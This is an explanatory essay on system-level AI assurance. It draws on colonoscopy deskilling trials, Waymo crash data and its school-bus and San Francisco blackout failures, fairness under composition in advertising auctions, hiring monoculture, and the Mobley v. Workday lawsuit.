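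The study was observational and compared two periods, so the software may not be the cause. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped separate these explanations. Other researchers have reported the opposite result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal.

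A Norwegian trial then tested the question more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
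|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Afterwards they were no better or worse than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. The experienced doctors showed no clear change at any stage, but the confidence interval for their results after the software was removed includes a fall to about 23%. That would be slightly smaller than the fall in Poland, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

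The Norwegian trial makes a large, rapid loss of skill seem less likely. But the trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in its last stage. Neither study can show what happens to doctors who use AI every day for ten years, or to those who never learn to work without it.

The size of the effect matters because the doctor is also the backup. If the software fails for a day, patients depend on how well the doctor works alone, just as the pedestrian in front of SMIRK depended on the driver to brake. A hospital can check this on its own by occasionally switching the software off and comparing results. But if every hospital in a country used the same software and it failed everywhere at once, no hospital could send its patients to doctors who had kept in practice. Someone with information about hospitals across the country would have to plan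 for that.

### Several tools and one patient

None of the trials and recall studies above tested several AI tools together on the same patients. Ren and colleagues, for example, analysed each device separately. These studies therefore do not show whether tools that are safe alone remain safe when used together.

Using several alarms together will probably cause some trouble. Suppose a ward uses five alarms for five different conditions, and each raises an alert for 18% of patients, as the Epic model did. If the alerts are independent, about 63% of patients (1 − 0.82⁵) will trigger at least one. Nurses who could handle one alarm may start to ignore all five. In its trial, each maker would have tested only its own alarm, with nurses who still had time to respond.

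A trial could detect harm from combining two tools if it had four groups of wards: one with neither tool, one with tool A, one with tool B and one with both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 patients in 1,000 die with neither tool, 8 with A, 9 with B and 9 with both. A alone prevents two deaths and B alone prevents one, so together they should bring deaths down to 7. Combining them therefore leads to two more deaths than expected, which a trial without the fourth group would miss.

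Such trials would have to be very large. With four equal groups, a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a combined effect as to detect an effect of the same size from one tool alone. MASAI included more than 100,000 women and still did not establish whether interval cancers had fallen. A hospital with ten tools has 45 possible pairs, so nobody is going to run a trial of each pair.

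Routine monitoring is a more realistic option. The hospital can count how many alerts each nurse receives from all the tools together and how many go unanswered, and it can introduce new tools on a few wards at a time. It can do this whether or not the FDA reviews the software, since both kinds run on the same wards. The makers can't do this monitoring for the hospital, because each normally sees only its own product's alerts.

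## What the records of driverless cars show

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are better documented than most medical devices. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required robotaxi operators to report any contact with another vehicle, a person or property.

Driverless cars are also a good test of local assurance. Each company operates its cars in areas it has mapped, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of each company's operating domain. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs nearly 4,000 cars and publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars crash. If examining one system in one setting is enough to assure the safety of any vehicle, it should be enough for these cars.

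### Crashes per mile

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the main comparisons, which Waymo's researchers published in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano and colleagues first compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. In 2025 the researchers extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found that collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction.

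Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The middle column below shows the estimated number of crashes human-driven cars would have had over the same distance in the same places. The first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
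|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

If one treats the human rate as exact, these counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes. The interval for serious crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because there were only three of them. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

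Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even if there were no fatal crashes.

### How Waymo built the human benchmark

The figures for human drivers start from police records and state estimates of miles driven. They cover only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and they exclude freeways. Waymo's researchers then make two adjustments.

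The human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles includes an adjustment for crashes that people don't report to the police. A federal estimate puts the unreported share of injury crashes at 32%, so the police figure is divided by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

They also give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They can't adjust for the time of day, because the state publishes its mileage only as an annual average. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results provide little evidence about winter driving elsewhere.

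Crash comparisons can also mislead if they use different units for human drivers and Waymo. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo cars in crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Waymo's own comparison counts vehicles for both groups.

### What critics say about the comparison

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several objections, among them that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the results mostly show that automatic emergency braking works.

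Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that seems to explain little of their lower rate of injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

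The point about distracted drivers is harder to answer. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive people, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The company argues that its cars replace the present mix of drivers, so that mix is the right comparison. This is reasonable for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but it doesn't establish that robotaxis drive better than a careful person.

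The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, checked the record independently. Its researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that people would probably have reported 159 of them to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

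The results varied by city. In San Francisco, the IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The IIHS included crashes without injuries, which explains some of the difference, and differences between the two benchmarks may explain the rest. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the study covered only 555,000 miles there. At the study's average human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, which is too few for a meaningful comparison.

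All of this concerns one company, Waymo. The IIHS study also included 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but mileage was available only for Waymo, according to Claims Journal (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports, which doesn't require mileage. This can show, for example, whether an unusual share of a company's crashes are rear-end collisions, but not how often the company crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the problem as the lack of a common yardstick.

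Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that combined safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams. Waymo's totals also pool every version of its software, so a new fault could take a long time to show up in them. Two problems from 2025 and 2026 illustrate his concern.

### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. These stops are common in cities and well within the conditions a robotaxi is designed to handle.

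An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus in September 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The case led the Austin school district to review footage from its own buses, and by December it had found 20 violations since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* (2025). In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

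Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. It updated the software on 17 November. Three days later, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. In December, Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, which for robotaxis means a software update.

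The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes one on 12 January:

1. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. The assistant answered "No".
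4. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

Here the car had stopped correctly, and the check by a human remote assistant made the outcome worse. Anyone who wrote a safety case assuming that the assistant was a reliable backup would have missed this risk. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. The district has reported thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers could therefore be true. Checking it would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met and how many of those they passed, and the same figures for human drivers.

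On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin had counted 20 incidents by 11 December and only 24 by late January, so NHTSA presumably has later cases or cases from elsewhere. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

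Other faults have appeared inside the domain. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that a car entered a flooded road in San Antonio and that cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks. Some of its details about the January bus incident are wrong, so its other claims need checking. According to the article, Waymo responded to the flooding by removing high-risk roads from its service area while it worked on a technical fix. If that is accurate, local assurance worked as engineers intend, but only after the failure.

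### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services, that the answer usually comes promptly. Waiting a few seconds seems sensible for one car at one dark light.

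At about 5 p.m., more requests began arriving than the assistants could handle quickly. Waymo has not said how many assistants it had, but an invented example shows how fast a queue can grow. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. The cars hardly wait at 35 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes, even though the software in each car has not changed since the day before.

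Cars waiting at intersections added to the traffic, which delayed other cars. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies the internet and society, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistants treat each car as a separate problem. This resembles a deadlock in which two cars each wait for the other to give way, but here one company owned all the cars.

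Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. During the outage, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this counts stops as cars, which averaged about two stops each. Some stops had causes other than the outage, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

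### What the city saw

San Francisco's emergency services were unusually busy that day. Emergency calls were about 40% above average and calls to the fire department 58% above. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, describes how the stalled cars added to the work:

- A Waymo car was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., and they had to move it to let other units in. This was well before the surge in requests that Waymo describes.
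- A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. A dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.
- Stalled cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, once for 41 minutes.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted the company himself. The remote assistants and the hotline both became overloaded during the emergency, so the people trying to clear the road couldn't reach the company that controlled the cars.

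The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It concedes that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also thinks the count is too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests, given hotline staff more training, and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

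These changes seem sensible, but the first reduces requests for confirmation, which Waymo introduced as a precaution, so the cars handle more dark intersections without it. The safest amount of checking depends on how many cars may need it at once, which nobody can learn by testing one car.

Waymo could have foreseen the problem without a central overseer. It owned the cars and employed or contracted the assistants, so it could have simulated a citywide power cut with its whole fleet. It also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the hotline five times during another emergency and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor. A safety case could have covered all this if it had addressed the fleet and its support staff rather than the car alone.

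### Why the crash rate hardly changes

If a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything and the patient gets worse during the 40-minute delay, no crash report will record it. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed to them. It excludes these crashes because police data treat human drivers the same way. This makes the comparison fair, but it means that indirect effects aren't counted for either group. Cars that pass a school bus without hitting a child aren't counted either.

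Rates per mile also average over years of driving, so one bad evening changes them little. Even if the power cut had caused ten extra injury crashes, the reduction in Waymo's table would have fallen only from about 82% to 81%.

Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and one evening of stalled cars is unlikely to have done comparable harm. Stalled cars could do that much harm in a larger emergency, when blocked evacuation routes would matter far more. The damage would depend on the size of the fleet. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

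### When several companies share the road

There is much less evidence about fleets from rival companies. The state regulator asked whether other companies' cars had also stalled in the power cut, but Waymo did not address this in its reply. The federal reports cover many operators but describe one crash at a time, so they are a poor way to find out whether two fleets delayed each other.

San Francisco expects several more companies to run driverless cars on its streets. Each company's fleet could pass a power-cut test on its own, yet in a real power cut its cars could still get stuck behind another company's. A dispatcher would have several hotlines to call, and if the companies relied on the same mobile network, they could all lose contact with their cars at the same time.

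The city has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet, and to make companies test them with public agencies through discussions and, on request, on the road. An exercise with two or more fleets would provide evidence no company can produce alone. But the proposal covers each company's own plan, so someone would still have to bring the companies together.

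### Who found the problems and who could fix them

| Problem | Who found it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Cars passed school buses | A television station and a school district | Waymo could change the software, and NHTSA could investigate and require correction. The district could only ask. |
| A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Federal accident investigators, using video | Waymo could improve its procedures. The investigators can only recommend changes. |
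| Cars stalled in the power cut | Waymo, emergency staff, transit drivers and members of the public | Waymo could change the cars and add staff. State regulators could attach conditions to its permit or suspend it. |
| Crash rates are missing for other companies | Independent researchers | The companies could publish their mileage, or NHTSA could seek to require it. |

Outsiders found much of this because they had their own sources of information, such as cameras on buses and emergency call records, but they had little power to correct it. When the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at school hours, the company "respectfully declined", according to the district's police chief in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

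The bodies with legal power over the cars all regulate vehicles or transport, so these cases are no argument for a single regulator of all AI. They do show that a sector's regulator needs to look at whole fleets and share what it learns. California's commission already collects reports of long stops, but San Francisco can't see the details because Waymo claims confidentiality. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company wouldn't say at a January conference how many cars had stalled. It released the total number of stops three weeks later. In March it still refused to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car, which they need to estimate how long the queue could become in the next emergency.

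## Fairness and accountability in one system and across many

When a robotaxi stalled in San Francisco, the city could identify the company responsible. But a job applicant rejected by ten employers may not know whether software ranked the applications, who made that software, or whether all ten employers used it. Someone must still be answerable for the result, and the professions have long had a way of assigning that responsibility.

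### What a profession supplies

A doctor must put the patient's interests first. If she neglects this duty, the patient can sue her and a medical board can take away her licence. A profession therefore imposes duties on its members and penalises those who break them, without any general law on AI. A hospital that buys a new AI program already employs people who are accountable in this way.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the people who build AI have nothing comparable. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled the principles of medical ethics. He thought the principles worked in medicine because of the institutions around them, and that AI development lacked four things:

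- A common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. A private developer's main duty is to its shareholders.
- A professional history. Medicine's rules became more specific after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many fields and have no agreed account of what a good developer does.
- Tested methods for putting principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents. "Fair" has several incompatible meanings, and developers have to choose one for themselves.
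- Legal and professional accountability. A software engineer whose professional body expels him can carry on working, because in most countries he needs no licence.

Mittelstadt also cited evidence that codes of ethics do little alone. One study found that the code of the ACM, a large association of computer scientists, had little effect on software engineers' decisions. A meta-analysis found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. The law has changed somewhat since 2019, and the EU AI Act will impose legal duties on makers of hiring software.

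AI used within a profession comes with some of what Mittelstadt found missing. A radiologist who reads mammograms with Transpara still owes a duty to each woman, but she can answer only for what she can notice. She may spot a wrong mark on one image, but she reads too few cancers to notice whether the program misses slightly more of them in one ethnic group. With IDx-DR, no clinician reads the image. Mittelstadt found it odd that societies license doctors but not the people who build systems to replace a doctor's judgement, and he suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems first.

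Hiring has much less to inherit. Recruiters generally need no licence, and their client is the employer, not the applicant.

Mittelstadt thought general principles were too abstract to guide anyone until people in each field worked out what those principles required, and he wanted binding accountability in each sector and organisation. He was therefore not arguing for one framework for every field.

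### A biased score and its correction

American hospitals and insurers have used a commercial risk score to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

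The software did not use race. The researchers compared how many chronic illnesses Black and white patients with the same score had. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients had 3.8. A good measure of need would have given equally sick people equal scores.

The cause was that the maker had trained the software to predict the cost of each patient's care. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing only its cost predictions would not have revealed the problem. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in health would raise the share of Black patients among those the software automatically identified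 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The maker then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker built a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. It reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test version, so the result doesn't show how soon hospitals benefited.

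Auditing one system at a time worked here, because nobody needed to know about any other AI product to find or correct the fault. Professional duties had not been enough to reveal the fault, since each doctor saw only her own patients. Finding it took researchers with access to the scores and to thousands of medical records.

### When two fair advertisers compete

An audit like this can still miss unfairness that arises when two products compete for the same person. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved this for a strict definition of fairness, under which people who are similar for some purpose must have similar chances. If D(u, v) measures how much two people u and v differ in what matters for the purpose, from 0 to 1, and p_u and p_v are their chances of a good outcome, then fairness requires

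|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Two equally qualified people, for whom D is 0, must therefore have exactly equal chances.

Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two women are equally qualified for a job and one has just had a baby. An employer has an 80% chance of bidding to show each woman a job advertisement. A seller of household goods has a 60% chance of bidding for the new mother and a 10% chance of bidding for the other woman, which is fair for its purpose if new mothers are more likely to buy. The seller pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. The new mother then has a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) of seeing the job advertisement, and the other woman has a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8).

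Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks for which people differ in relevant ways, and any rule for choosing between bidders, some pair of individually fair bidding strategies will produce an unfair result. Not every pair does, and in the example the gap disappears if the seller bids equally for both women. Dwork and Ilvento also cite a real case from a study by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which advertising that was meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some people's attention.

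An employer who tries to correct this alone can end up hiding it. Suppose a quarter of the qualified women are new mothers and the seller wins all of them. The employer notices that its advertisement reaches 60% of qualified men but fewer women, so it bids more for women in general until it reaches 80% of those who are not new mothers, which is 60% of qualified women overall. An auditor who compares men and women will find no gap, even though no new mothers see the advertisement. The employer may also be unable to check for this, because the law may forbid it to collect data on who has children.

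The platform that runs the auction can fix this. In Dwork and Ilvento's method, the platform picks one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every user, and applies only that advertiser's bidding rule. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both women see the job advertisement 40% of the time. The advertisers don't have to change anything or share any data. Someone must oversee their joint behaviour, but the company that already runs the auction can do it.

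It also reduces the total number of advertisements the platform shows. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) reports a proof that no method can guarantee this kind of fairness in every category and still give good results overall. Some fair allocations are worse for every user. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) gives the example of Bob, who is highly qualified for a credit card but is also looking for daycare. A rule that shows him as many credit card advertisements as other qualified people may leave less room for daycare advertisements.

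A proposed compromise lets each user choose a few favourite categories, and ensures that nobody else gets more advertisements in those categories in total than that user does. A new mother who wanted a job could then choose jobs as a category, but she would have to know that she had been missing job advertisements.

### When every employer says no

Most job applicants need only one employer to accept them. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 50% chance of rejection at each of ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten follow the same model's decision, it is 50%. In both cases, an auditor at any one employer would find that it rejects 50% of such applicants.

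A shared model can also make a small difference between groups matter more. American enforcement guidelines treat it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. A tool that selects 50% of men and 42% of women passes this test, since 42 is 84% of 50. If ten employers made independent decisions at those rates, about 0.1% of men and 0.4% of women who applied to all ten would be rejected every time. If the employers all followed one model, the figures would be 50% and 58%.

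Equal average acceptance rates at each institution can also hide a difference in how many people are accepted somewhere. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance at each institution, while in another group half have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in, so both groups average 75%. After two independent applications, 93.75% of the first group have at least one acceptance, but only 87.5% of the second. Dwork and Ilvento regard this gap as partly a technicality, because no two individuals' chances have moved further apart. An auditor still has to decide whether to compare the groups on each application or on whether people end up with at least one acceptance.

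Real employers' decisions probably fall between fully independent and identical. Employers advertise different jobs and set different criteria, and their recruiters sometimes overrule the software. As with two programs that check the same scans, how often employers all reject the same applicant depends on how correlated their decisions are, which nobody can measure from one employer's records.

Shared software can also leave employers with worse hires. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either a shared algorithm or its own human evaluator, then hires the highest-ranked person still available. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms will choose,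 even though their combined hires would be better if both used humans.

A small invented case shows how this can happen. There are three candidates, one excellent and two unsuitable. A firm's own recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. For the algorithm, the figures are 60%, 20% and 20%. Each firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate is then:

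| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 40.0% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, slightly less than the 40.6% they would have if both used their recruiters. This is because the second firm takes the next name on the same list, while a separate list would give it a fresh chance to spot someone the first firm missed. The two firms do best together when only one uses the algorithm, which gives the excellent candidate an 85% chance of a job, compared with 80% when both use it.

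### How often systems fail the same people

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compares the rate at which every system fails the same person with the rate expected if failures were independent. In the case of ten employers using one model, the first rate is about 500 times the second. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably made failures fall more on the same people. Sharing an underlying general model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

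In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for text, images and speech across 11 data sets. More people got a wrong result from every system than chance would predict. When an individual system improved, the number of such people rarely fell much, which suggests that the improvements mostly helped people whom another system already served well. In tests on images of skin disease, they also found racial disparities in the models' joint failures that were absent from dermatologists' judgements.

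The overlap could come from shared components, but also from cases that are hard for anyone. Toups and colleagues checked this and found that ambiguity and human error explained only part of the overlap.

Different suppliers don't guarantee different mistakes either. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 language models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if each had guessed at random among three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly found that changing the vendor brought no detectable benefit beyond changing the model.

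Kim and colleagues also tested CV screening, and the effects on simulated hiring were consistent with the theory. None of these studies followed real applicants from one employer to the next, so the true rate of uniform rejection is unknown.

### The case for a shared model

Ten recruiters working without a shared model would still be biased. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago thousands of invented CVs for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls than equivalent CVs with Black-sounding names. Many people share the same prejudices, so recruiters who never consult one another can still reject the same people.

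Correcting one model is also much easier than correcting thousands of recruiters. The maker of the care-management score could have fixed it for all its customers with one update. Faults are easier to find, too, if somebody can pool the results. An auditor needs data on about 600 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% for men and 42% for women. A small employer might take years to get that many applicants, but a large supplier's customers could together get them in a day.

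The example of ten rejections also exaggerates the effect on employment, since it leaves out the number of jobs. If ten employers have ten vacancies, ten people will get them whichever software the employers use. In a mathematical model of a large job market, Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) finds that a shared algorithm gives more applicants their first choice of employer and makes the result depend less on how many applications each person can send. But the shared algorithm also tends to select weaker applicants, because employers lose the benefit of many separate opinions.

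*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice or their own interests. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in markets like those it models, and leaves other models for future work. This result is more reassuring about efficiency than about fairness, because total welfare can stay high while the same people lose out every time.

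### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing who is legally responsible for a hiring tool that many employers share. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, alleges that he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools, sometimes within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. The company says it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, though not every customer uses the AI features. Workday denies discriminating, and the court has not decided whether its tools discriminate.

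Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

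*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains the limit set on a software maker's responsibility. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday may be responsible for what its own AI does, but not for criteria that an employer chose.

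This division seems sensible, but one rejection can involve both. An employer might set a minimum qualification, then interview only the applicants the AI ranks highest among those who meet it. Judge Lin has deferred the question of whether any disadvantage came from the employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms.

In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can use federal age discrimination law to challenge practices that disadvantage older people, even unintentionally (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed a claim to proceed that the software relies on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). These gaps may reflect illness, much as low medical costs may reflect poor access to care.

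To prove such a claim, the applicants need the kind of data that Obermeyer's team had. In May 2026 they asked for the applicant data of Workday's customers, but Strydom reports that the court refused because the data belongs to the employers. The data is on Workday's servers, but in separate accounts that Workday's contracts prevent it from freely opening. The court also ruled that Workday can keep its bias tests of one tool confidential, because its lawyers used them to give legal advice.

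A hiring tool shared by hundreds of employers ought to be easier to audit than hundreds of separate tools, but the evidence is scattered among those employers. An employment regulator could compare the tool's selection rates by age or race if it had the power to collect results from all of them, and it wouldn't need authority over medical devices or cars to do so.

In September the applicants asked to sue Workday as a class, arguing that the case was too costly and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic, according to Hoff (2026) in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. They contend that Workday's tools apply the same screening logic across employers, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire* from the law firm Duane Morris.

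Workday opposed this on 10 November. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim under a provisional order from May 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- The case concerns three features, which two different companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
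- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the applicants obtained doesn't include it.
- The applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications for any popular job end in rejection or silence, so the same outcomes could occur at quite different rates. But the argument does show that many of the rejections may have had nothing to do with the AI. The third argument partly reflects the applicants' failure to get the employers' data.

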